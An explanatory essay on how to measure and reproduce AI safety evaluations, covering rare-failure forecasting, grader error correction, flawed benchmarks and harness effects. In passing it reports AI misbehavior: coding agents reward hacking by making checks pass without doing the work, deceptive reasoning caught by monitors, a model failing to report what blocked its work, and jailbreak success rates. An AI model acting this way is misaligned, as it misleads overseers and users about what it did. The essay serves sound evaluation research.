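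Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a prompt which has produced only safe answers may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. They estimate this chance for each prompt by sampling many answers or by using the probabilities the model assigns to a particular harmful text. The highest chance in a set of prompts tends to rise steadily as the set grows. After a mathematical transformation, the ten highest values lie roughly on a straight line, which the researchers extend to much larger sets.

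Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider set of tests on the single riskiest prompt, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. About a third of those forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. The method also assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, and a line through ten points can shift a lot when one of them changes.

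Another approach breaks a rare failure into more common stages. If one run in ten reaches the first warning stage, one in ten of those reaches the next, and so on for six stages, the failure occurs in one run in a million, but a tester can measure each stage with a moderate number of runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses this idea for probabilities between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It works only if the tester has a score that shows how close a run is to failure. The tester could easily miss an agent that deletes a folder without passing through the warning stages.

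Both methods require the tester to know what failure to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next run will contain a type of failure nobody has seen yet. The classic method, Good-Turing, divides the number of failure types that have appeared exactly once by the number of runs. If 12 types have each appeared once in 1,000 runs, the chance that the next run will show a new one is about 1.2 percent.

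Li and colleagues produce an upper bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it, so the tester can extend the test after seeing the results or stop as soon as the bound is low enough. They tried the method on about 5,000 records of programmers using coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 types. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to bring the bound on the chance of an unseen type of failure below 10 percent. That is a modest result for so many sessions, though many of these failures were presumably minor.

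A larger sample also doesn't help if the test conditions differ from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to study how well OpenAI could forecast its models' misbehavior. For one kind of misbehavior, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product.

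### The limits of testing

Engineers debated this question about aircraft software long before language models. The usual target for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft was fewer than one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting that rate with 95 percent confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that testing could not establish software reliability at that level. They also rejected the apparent shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of the program and multiplying the versions' failure rates. Multiplying is valid only if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do would take just as much testing.

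The same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London made the point in terms of what an observer should believe. If you start with no view about a system's failure rate and see it run for some time without failing, you should expect only about an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. So after 30,000 clean runs, there is about an even chance of at least one failure in the next 30,000, which a service with a million uses a day gets through in about 43 minutes.

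One reply is that most claims about AI models are less demanding. Ordinary testing can establish a bound of 1 in 10,000, and a developer can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, which nobody could do with a new aircraft. This is a good answer when the failure is a coding agent losing a folder that the customer has backed up. It doesn't help with failures that would be intolerable even once in a billion uses. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can put an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen failures if an event too rare to detect can cause unlimited damage.

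Another reply is that people can have a view about a system before testing it. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that evidence about a system's design could add to what testing shows, but doubted that it could add enough to reach one in a billion. In 2012, Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby analyzed systems where such evidence can add a lot. These systems pair a complicated component with a backup simple enough that it might have no faults.

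Suppose testing shows that the coding agent tries to delete something outside its folder in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks, and the operating system has a simple permission check that should block every attempt. Engineers study the check and put the chance that it has any flaw at 1 in 1,000. A deletion can get through only if the check has a flaw, and at worst a flawed check stops none. The chance of a deletion outside the folder in a given task is then at most 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 1,000, or one in a million, provided that a flaw in the check wouldn't make the agent try more often. Testing that figure directly would take 3 million runs with no such deletion.

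However, the engineers' 1 in 1,000 is a judgment about one piece of software, and no number of agent runs can confirm it. The one in a million is also an average over two possibilities. Most likely the check works and there will be no stray deletions, but if it is flawed, a service with a million uses a day could have a thousand stray deletions daily.

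## Checking that the score measures the behavior

Sample size calculations assume that every run is labeled correctly. OpenAI estimates that 99.9534 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs will not violate its harassment policy, which leaves 466 violations per million. People can't read enough outputs to count anything that rare, so estimates like this depend on an automated grader, a program or model that labels each output. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless output in 2,000 would report 500 violations per million for a model that never harassed anyone.

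A score has construct validity if it measures what its users think it measures. Running more tests can't fix a score that measures the wrong thing, because a larger sample only makes the score more precise. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports that a review of 445 benchmark articles found that only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even those methods usually account only for chance variation.

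### From the behavior to the score

Testers turn a behavior into a score by defining the behavior, choosing tasks in which it could occur, having a grader label the results, and combining the labels into a number. Suppose buyers of the coding agent worry about losing work. The developer defines losing work as deleting a file outside the assigned folder, gives the agent short programming exercises, scans the transcripts for delete commands, and reports a percentage. The definition leaves out files that the agent ruins inside the folder. The exercises may never give the agent a reason to leave the folder, and the scan misses deletions by scripts. The percentage could also be a share of tasks or a share of attempts, which are different numbers.

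*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in published attack success rates, which report how often jailbreaks get a model to comply with harmful requests. Most of these studies define safety as refusal, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. In one set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, models complied with 31 to 52 percent without any jailbreak, partly because many were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Only one of the ten prompts about political activities clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy forbids.

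Another study reported that its jailbreak succeeded 89 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for a rival. But it graded the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt for its own method, and only a single response for the rival. A prompt with a 1 percent chance of success will succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98 percent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 prompts to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each with no jailbreak, and 83 percent of the prompts succeeded at least once.

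A benchmark's labels can track something irrelevant. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, examined six benchmarks that test whether models recognize danger from a combination of text and images. For example, a request for camera settings to photograph moving trains is harmless if the photographer is above a rail yard but dangerous if they are on the track. In the chat portion of one benchmark, MSSBench, the unsafe photos tended to be larger. A rule that called every image more than 640 pixels long or wide unsafe was right in 82.3 percent of 1,200 cases. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, at 88.4 percent.

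A score of 80 percent on that benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model understands the scenes, and it isn't evidence that the models used image size either. Barrios and Barrios built a corrected set on which the size rule does no better than chance, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0 percent on it. Two of the other commercial models scored almost the same as before.

A model's correct label may not predict what it does for a user. One small model labeled a scene on a track unsafe when asked to classify it, but when asked only for camera settings, it recommended shutter speeds and didn't mention the danger.

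### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model's fix passes if it satisfies tests that the model can't see. Developers used the score for years as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them:

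- In 35.5 percent, the tests were too strict and rejected correct solutions. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem never mentions.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the problem didn't ask for.
- The other 5.1 percent had miscellaneous flaws.

OpenAI chose problems that its model tended to fail, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 or so problems behind that figure are 16 percent of the 500, so even an excellent programmer might not score much above 84 percent. The best models had reached 80.9 percent. Some had also been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to a parameter it had learned from a later version of the software.

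Automated tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of these projects to review 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers' approval rate for the AI-written fixes was 24 percentage points below the automated score.

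METR found a correct fix that the tests had rejected in only 1 of the 27 problems it checked. OpenAI's audit looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, whether or not they had. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a bad test makes no difference when the fix is wrong anyway.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement benchmark, then withdrew the recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most about 70 percent, but the best score was 80.3 percent, so some of the passes must have come from broken tasks. A few of the broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass.

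### Correcting a rate for the grader's errors

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags. Its specificity is the share of clean runs that it correctly leaves unflagged. The rate it reports combines real failures that it caught with clean runs that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

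true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI graders. Suppose a grader with 90 percent sensitivity and 98.5 percent specificity flags 2 percent of the coding agent's runs for stray deletions. The true rate is (0.02 + 0.985 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.985 − 1), or about 0.6 percent. In 10,000 runs, the numbers would look like this:

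| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray deletion | 51 | 6 | 57 |
| No stray deletion | 149 | 9,794 | 9,943 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

About three in four flags are false alarms. The grader is right about most clean runs, but there are so many clean runs that the small share it wrongly flags outnumbers the real deletions.

The correction is very sensitive to specificity when the behavior is rare. The estimated true rate would be zero with a specificity of 98 percent and 1.1 percent with a specificity of 99 percent. Testers have to estimate specificity from transcripts that people have checked, and 200 clean ones aren't nearly enough here. Lee and colleagues' confidence interval, which includes uncertainty about the grader, would run from zero to about 2 percent.

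*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a more common outcome, whether items from different reviewers were similar. Its grader had a sensitivity of 87.1 percent and a specificity of 96.8 percent, measured on 164 pairs. If that grader flagged 2 percent of an agent's runs, the correction would give a negative rate, because false alarms alone should have flagged about 3.2 percent.

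For the coding agent, it would be less work for people to read all 200 flagged transcripts and remove the false alarms. To estimate how many deletions the grader missed, the tester could plant 100 stray deletions in other transcripts and count how many it catches. If it catches 90, its sensitivity is probably between 82 and 95 percent, and the 51 confirmed deletions imply a true rate of 0.54 to 0.62 percent, before allowing for chance variation in the 51. This works only if the planted deletions are as hard to spot as real ones.

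Developers sometimes publish precision, the share of flags that are correct, instead of specificity, but precision falls as a behavior gets rarer. AEI, a Washington think tank, reports that OpenAI's monitor for deceptive reasoning had a precision of 81 percent and a sensitivity of 84 percent. The monitor flagged 4.8 percent of responses from o3 and 2.1 percent from GPT-5. If the 81 percent was for o3 and the monitor wrongly flagged clean responses from both models equally often, its precision for GPT-5 would be only about 55 percent. The true rate of deceptive reasoning would then have fallen from 4.6 to 1.4 percent, a larger drop than in the flag rate.

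### When the grader finds nothing

A clean result is weaker evidence when the grader misses failures. If the grader catches every stray deletion, 3,000 runs without a flag put the upper bound on the deletion rate at 0.1 percent. If it misses some, the tester has to divide that bound by the fraction of deletions the grader catches.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compared several graders with a much stronger model. The smallest grader missed 44 percent of the cases that the stronger model rated as severe. If that grader flags nothing in 3,000 runs, the upper bound on the rate of severe cases is about 0.18 percent, not the 0.1 percent it would be if the grader missed none. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes about 5,350 runs with nothing flagged.

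Graders often err by missing the behavior they are meant to detect. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests graders on human rights violations, three of the models missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. For one of them, the ratio was about twenty to one.

A count of zero can also be suspicious. A grader with 98.5 percent specificity should raise about 45 false alarms in 3,000 runs of an agent that never deletes anything, so if it raises none, the evaluators should check that the grader was working.

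### Agreement with people and between graders

Developers often defend a grader by reporting how often it agrees with people or with another grader, but high agreement is easy to get when most cases are safe. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), two graders agreed on 90.25 percent of 400 responses. A grader that called every response safe would have agreed with the first one 84.5 percent of the time. The two graders flagged 75 responses between them but agreed on only 36, and either grader could be wrong about any of the other 39.

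Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. It is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree. For these two, it is about 0.59. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), 95.2 percent agreement between two graders on unsafe answers gave a kappa of only 0.67. The main grader agreed more closely with a person who labeled 185 responses without seeing the grader's labels, with a kappa of 0.86. A simple keyword search missed most of the unsafe answers.

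AI graders sometimes do as well as people. *Chain of Risk* (2026) had two models and three people rate 80 examples for severity. When they rated models' reasoning, pairs of people gave the same rating 80.9 percent of the time, and a person and a model did so 84.7 percent of the time. But a grader that does well on one subject may do badly on another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were better at recognizing violent content than unsafe financial advice. A developer should therefore measure its grader's errors on the task the claim is about.

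A study that compares models should also measure the grader's error rates separately for each model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against two systems, and the grader correctly classifies 80 percent of the responses from each. On the first system, the grader recognizes 90 percent of successful attacks and wrongly counts 30 percent of failed ones as successes, so it reports a success rate of 60 percent. On the second, it recognizes 76 percent of successful attacks and miscounts 16 percent of failed ones, so it reports 46 percent. The second system looks safer only because the grader's error rates differ between the two.

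Correcting two models' scores with the same grader error rates can make the comparison between them more misleading. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on multiple-choice questions with known answers. On biology questions, the graders were much better at recognizing one model's correct answers than the other's. In one comparison, the shared correction confidently favored the less accurate model. Correcting each model's score with its own error rates avoids this bias but requires people to label answers from both models. It is also unreliable if the grader does little better than chance.

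### Rewording the grader's instructions

Most AI graders work from a rubric or written policy. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested whether the policy's wording affects the graders' verdicts. The researchers gave four small models a policy to apply to transcripts of agents at work, then changed only the policy. Three people checked that the reworded versions kept the same meaning. The researchers also ran the original policy three times on each transcript to see how often verdicts changed by chance.

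Moving the policy's exceptions to the front, a cosmetic change, altered up to 9.1 percent of verdicts beyond chance variation. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one, a real change, altered 32 to 71 percent, almost always from unsafe to safe. The real change altered at least three times as many verdicts, so the claim in the paper's abstract that graders respond to both kinds of change with "comparable strength" is an exaggeration. Even so, a cosmetic effect of a few percent is far too large for a claim about one failure in 1,000 runs.

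A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better. Rewording the policy changed no more of its verdicts than repeating the original did. About 31 percent of its verdicts that changed were on clear-cut cases, but these changes look like ordinary inconsistency rather than an effect of the wording.

The strict and lenient results matter even if a developer has an excellent grader. With one of the small models, 141 of 200 transcripts went from unsafe to safe under the more lenient policy. A developer could accurately report the score under either policy, so readers need the rubric to interpret it.

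### When nobody knows the right labels

Sometimes there are no trusted labels to compare with. Gautam and colleagues consider a Norwegian public agency choosing between AI models, with no Norwegian safety benchmark to use. They propose checking three things:

- whether the score separates an ordinary model from a copy altered to stop refusing requests
- whether it depends mainly on the model being tested, rather than on the model that asks the questions or the grader
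- whether it stays about the same when the test is repeated

The score passed the paper's own test. With reliable graders and questioners, an ordinary model scored higher than an altered one in at least 89 percent of random pairings. The tested model affected the score most, but the questioner and grader also had substantial effects. A single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, so one run would not have been enough.

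These checks can help reject a bad test, but a test that measured only how often a model refuses could pass all three and still miss dangerous advice the model gave. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prove that the scores reflect safety in real use. To show that they do, the agency would need people who know its work to decide which answers would cause harm.

### How courts and auditors check a grader

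In a US federal court, a developer would usually need an expert to explain what the scores prove. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed a method's known or potential error rate among the factors a judge may consider before admitting such testimony. If the judge admits it, the other side's lawyer can cross-examine the expert. The lawyer might show the expert ten flagged transcripts and ask which ones contain a real deletion, or ask why the developer measured the grader's errors on a different model. Cross-examination can expose a bad grader, but only if the lawyer has the transcripts and knows what to ask.

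An auditor can test the grader directly. US audit standards recognize reperformance, in which the auditor independently repeats a procedure the company carried out. Here, that means re-grading a sample of transcripts without seeing the original labels. Failures are rare, so a random sample could miss them. In the 10,000-run example, a random sample of 100 transcripts would have a 57 percent chance of containing no stray deletions. The auditor should instead sample flagged and unflagged runs separately, and check the disk records for the unflagged ones.

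Auditors make mistakes too, so they can use METR's method of mixing in cases with known answers to measure how often their own reviewers are wrong. If the auditor and developer still disagree about many transcripts, the definition is probably unclear, and they need to clarify it before anyone calculates a new rate.

### What to ask the tester for

The tester should provide the full rubric, including the exact instructions given to any AI grader, and state which version of the grader it used. It should also provide a set of labels made by people who could not see the grader's labels, and state how many people labeled each transcript and how they resolved disagreements.

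The tester should measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity on the same task and model that the claim is about, and report the counts behind them. A specificity of 98.5 percent could mean 197 correct out of 200 or 19,700 out of 20,000, and only the second is precise enough for measuring a rare failure. Some developers publish much less. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra gave "barely any details" about an internal test of how often the model makes things up, and omitted even the number of test items.

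The tester should provide the raw transcripts, including the unflagged ones, so that others can regrade them. A tester who kept only the scores can't correct a grading error without running the whole test again.

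## Repeating the test with other software and other testers

Regrading old transcripts exposes scoring mistakes, but not faults in the runs themselves, such as a harness that crashes whenever the agent tries to leave its folder. To find those, someone has to repeat the test, preferably with different software. When people call a result reproducible, they can mean any of four things:

- Recomputation: the original code, applied to the original transcripts, gives the same number.
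- Rerun: new runs with the same configuration and harness give about the same result.
- Change of harness: the conclusion stays the same when different software runs the model.
- Independent replication: another team, with its own tasks and scoring, reaches the same conclusion.

Every claim should survive recomputation. What else it needs depends on its form:

| Claim | What it needs besides recomputation |
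|---|---|
| It has happened | An authentic transcript, plus a rerun if luck or a scoring error could explain the example |
| It happens at this rate | A rerun in the configuration that the claim names |
| It happens less often than this limit | A rerun, plus other harnesses if the claim covers them |
| This one does it less than that one | For two finished products, a rerun. For two models, several harnesses |
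| It happens for this reason | Reruns with and without the supposed cause, other harnesses and another team |

Independent replication strengthens any claim, but it matters most when the original tester profits from the result or left many choices undocumented. Papers often omit these details. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* because papers kept reporting different numbers for the same model on the same benchmark, and readers couldn't tell why.

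Recomputing a score does little on its own to show that the score is correct. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Anyone who had run the same code on the same data would have gotten the same wrong scores.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Identical requests often get different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable next fragment of text. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns testers about this variation, which it attributes partly to providers processing requests in batches.

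The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change the answer. In a common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1.

A model adds up huge numbers of products to calculate each probability. The server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, which changes the rounding. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but when two possible next fragments of text are almost equally probable, rounding can change which one ranks higher. Everything the model writes after that is based on a different text. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed controls the random draws and not the rounding.

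Agents also react to things outside the model, such as a slow command or a changed web page. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had MiniMax M3 attempt 45 programming tasks four times each in a harness called OpenCode. The model solved 82 percent of the tasks at least once, but its average success rate was 63 percent. A rerun should therefore match the original within a margin, but need not match it word for word.

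### How a harness changes behavior

The harness, which some researchers call a scaffold, controls what the model reads and what happens to its output. The system prompt can matter a great deal. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, described earlier, adding one sentence about how the system accepts code made many more agents cheat. The available tools also limit what an agent can do. An agent without a command line, for example, may have no way to delete a folder. In long runs, the harness also cuts or summarizes older text to manage the model's memory, which may remove the instruction to stay in the assigned folder.

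Harnesses also differ in their error handling and time limits. Zhang and colleagues found that Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness, has the model retry after a badly formatted tool call, while another, Pi CLI, restarts only after a different kind of error. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three harnesses, one of which kills any command after 30 seconds while the other two set no limit. A harness also has to parse the model's output to find the answer or tool call. If it can't read a correct answer, it may score the run as a failure.

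Some low scores mostly reflect runs that did not end normally. On AgentSkillOS, a benchmark in which agents choose skills and produce files, MiniMax M3 scored 93 out of 100 in OpenCode and 36 in Codex CLI. Only a little over a third of the Codex CLI runs ended normally with a result that could be graded, but those averaged about 95. In a safety test, the same fault would make the agent look better. An agent that crashes early has less time to delete anything, so a tester who counts crashed runs as clean will report a deletion rate that is too low.

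### One model in several harnesses

Zhang and colleagues ran four models in four harnesses, with the same tasks, tool permissions and budgets. The table shows some of the average scores out of 100, over four attempts at each task:

| Model and type of task | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3, programming | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, programming | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
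| MiniMax M3, long-context planning | 24.0 | 21.0 | 12.7 | 87.0 |
| Kimi K2.7, multi-day workflows | 58.7 | 70.4 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| MiniMax M3, multi-turn services | 51.0 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 45.1 |

MiniMax beat DeepSeek at programming by 31 points in the OpenCode harness but lost by 6 in Codex CLI. No harness was best for every kind of task. MiniMax got its highest planning score and its lowest programming score in Codex CLI, while the services scores barely depended on the harness.

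Kimi's scores of 12 are odd because almost all of those runs ended normally. In 40.5 percent of the Pi CLI runs, Kimi's reasoning at least once included a plan to act, but the response contained no tool call or visible text. Runs with this fault scored at most 1.3 points lower than runs without it, so something else must account for most of the gap.

Commercial models show the same effect. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of SWE-bench Pro in a standardized harness and 55.4 percent in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent.

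In a small study, chance can look like a harness effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only how the agent was set up to use its tools moved a model's score by up to 4 tasks out of 15. But when the researchers repeated one test with nothing changed, the score rose from 11 tasks to 13. A difference of a few tasks in a test this small is therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

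*SWE-Bench Pro V2* used 642 tasks and three models, and the harness mainly changed the number of tokens used (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi CLI, compared with 2.6 million in the harness with the 30-second limit. Testing with only one harness would still have hidden some faults. Two of the three harnesses gave agents a different version of Node, a programming tool, than the grader used, and 13 runs were lost when the grader crashed.

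More tasks won't fix a ranking that depends on the harness. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimate how much of the variation in models' measured scores comes from lasting differences between the models. For a test with t tasks and h harnesses:

reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models. T and H measure how much models differ in which tasks and which harnesses suit them, and E is the remaining variation. As the number of tasks, t, grows, the terms with T and E shrink toward zero, but H/h does not change. If H is as large as M, a test in one harness cannot have a reliability above 0.5, however many tasks it includes. With four harnesses, the limit is 0.8.

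On nine agent benchmarks, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking particular combinations of model and harness, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, and on a web-browsing benchmark only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had data from only two harnesses and none had more than three. Hardy and colleagues found that the scores themselves were less reliable than the rankings on every benchmark.

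### An automated auditor given different material

Those studies measured how well agents work, but measurements of misbehavior can shift just as much. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested Petri, a tool in which one AI model audits another. The auditing model invents a scenario and plays both the user and the computer system, trying to draw out a particular behavior from the target model. Other models then grade the transcript.

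One of the behaviors was reward hacking, here meaning that a coding agent makes a project's checks report success without doing the work. Some auditors got only their instructions. Others also got a real codebase for inspiration, or transcripts of the target model taking a benchmark on reward hacking. Each combination had about 20 runs, and three models graded each run from 1 to 10:

| Auditor and target | Instructions only | With codebase | With transcripts |
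|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

Two teams could therefore audit Grok 4.5 with the same tool, make no mistakes, and still report scores of 1.3 and 9.1. Even with instructions only, Grok 4.5's score depended on which model did the auditing.

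Slater and colleagues had given auditors the target's transcripts together with the abstract of the benchmark's paper, which describes ways that agents cheat. To check whether the auditors were learning the target's weaknesses from the transcripts, the researchers gave auditors the abstract alone. Most of the increase remained, so the auditors had apparently learned more from the description of cheating than from the transcripts.

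They then tried scenarios that another team had written for the same behavior, along with that team's larger library of codebases. When they used their own graders, codebases again lowered the scores in three of the four pairings, but transcripts no longer raised them. When they used the other team's yes-or-no graders, both effects were in the original direction, but neither was statistically significant. For the other two behaviors, sycophancy and helping with harmful requests, neither codebases nor transcripts had a consistent effect.

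None of these scores is a rate of cheating in ordinary use. The 9.1 is still good evidence that Grok 4.5 can be led to cheat, because an auditor looking for an example should use whatever material helps, but the 1.3 is weak evidence that it won't cheat. Slater and colleagues don't know why codebases lowered the scores. A codebase may have made the auditor less inventive, or it may have made the scenario more realistic and the target more careful. If the second explanation is right, the lower score could be the better guide to real use.

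### A study that audited itself

In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) gave models the same prompt several times, asked them to list the prompt's rules and conditions, and measured how much the lists overlapped. Sarkar ranked eight models by their consistency, then checked seven claims and assumptions behind the study. Only the claim that gpt-oss:120b was the least consistent model remained strongly supported. It ranked last in 99 percent of 10,000 random resamplings of the prompts.

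The other six fared worse:

- The top model kept first place in only 68 percent of the resamplings. Its score came from 3 prompts, while the runner-up's came from 22.
- Some prompts had been through more than one round of testing. Two reasonable rules for combining the rounds gave different results for four of the eight models, and the share of perfectly consistent results was 28 percent under one rule and 20 percent under the other.
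- The study also asked how many repeats a stable average needs. Either 50 or 80 of 98 averages settled down early, depending on whether a tolerance of 0.05 meant 5 percent or a twentieth of one item.
- Consistency didn't guarantee accuracy. Mistral's large model was slightly more consistent than its small one but made more errors.
- An earlier version said that DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models could not be used for the task. Sarkar withdrew this after finding that the harness gave up after 60 seconds and logged slow answers as failed connections.
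- Nobody could rerun the study as specified.

Sarkar couldn't confirm that the time limit had caused the failures, because the provider had since retired the models. By August 17, 2026, about ten weeks after the measurements, the provider had removed ten of the fifteen models the study named, including four of the eight it ranked. In a separate check on 11 models still available, eight failed when limited to 1,500 tokens of output but succeeded with 8,000, so a tester who saw only the failures could easily have blamed the models rather than the limit.

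The ranked models were open, so someone could run the retired ones from downloaded weights, although a different server might change the results. Outsiders can't do this when a developer withdraws a closed model. Sarkar could redo most of the analysis only because 293 raw outputs had survived. This was one small study of an unusual task, so it doesn't suggest that six out of seven claims in other evaluations are wrong. But Sarkar found all of the ranking's problems in data already on disk, where any other tester could look too.

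### A claim about a model or about a product

Suppose a developer finds that its new model often fails to mention what blocked its work, such as a missing file. The developer adds instructions to its own coding product and reports that they substantially reduce these omissions.

The test result applies to the model, but the improvement comes from instructions in the coding product. A company that puts the model in its own harness doesn't get those instructions, so it should plan for the higher rate of omissions unless it writes similar ones. A customer of the coding product should ask for the omission rate with the instructions, since a substantial reduction could still leave many omissions. The developer can also rewrite the instructions without changing the model, so a claim about the product may go out of date sooner than a claim about the model.

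Performance claims also mix the effects of the model and the software running it. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it advertised that computer tasks finished 1.9 times faster, a figure that reflected both the new model and an updated Codex harness. Someone using Astra in other software can't count on the same gain.

A finding from one harness may really be about the harness, as with Sarkar's 60-second limit, but readers will remember it as a fact about the model. This is the argument for accepting a finding only if it also holds in a different harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* goes further and argues that a score is well defined only as a property of the whole agent. That is too strict in practice. Hardy and colleagues found one benchmark that ranked models with a reliability of 0.84, so a claim about a model can be sound if the tester tries several harnesses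 and states which ones the claim covers.

The argument against repeating the test in other software is that customers use the harness they bought. If the coding agent deletes folders only in the harness its developer sells, customers who use that harness still lose their folders. Showing that the model behaves well in other software may help identify the cause, but it doesn't refute the customer's claim.

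Both arguments are right, but they apply to different claims. One failure in one deployed harness is enough to prove that a product failed, and repeated runs in that harness can measure the product's failure rate. Attributing the failure to the model, or ranking the model against another, requires evidence from several harnesses. The broadest claim is that a model is safe in whatever software customers build around it. A failure in one realistic harness refutes that claim, while finding no failures in one harness hardly supports it.

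### How to repeat a test

Official guidance on this is still new. NIST describes practices for reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". The international network's guidance, which builds on NIST's draft AI 800-2, notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, but it mostly leaves the testing of agents to other documents. For a claim about an agent, a reasonable procedure would be:

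1. Pin the configuration. The record should include everything listed earlier for transcripts, plus the provider and the version of the test code. Keep every raw output, and ask the developer how long the model will remain available.
2. Rerun a small part of the test and compare it with the published result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this because a provider may be serving a degraded version of the model. Investigate any large discrepancy before paying for the full test.
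3. Write down what will count as agreement before starting the full test.
4. Change the harness but keep the model, tasks and grader the same. If the prompts need adjusting for the new harness, adjust them on tasks that won't count toward the result. If the result changes, switch the system prompt, tools and limits one at a time to find out why.
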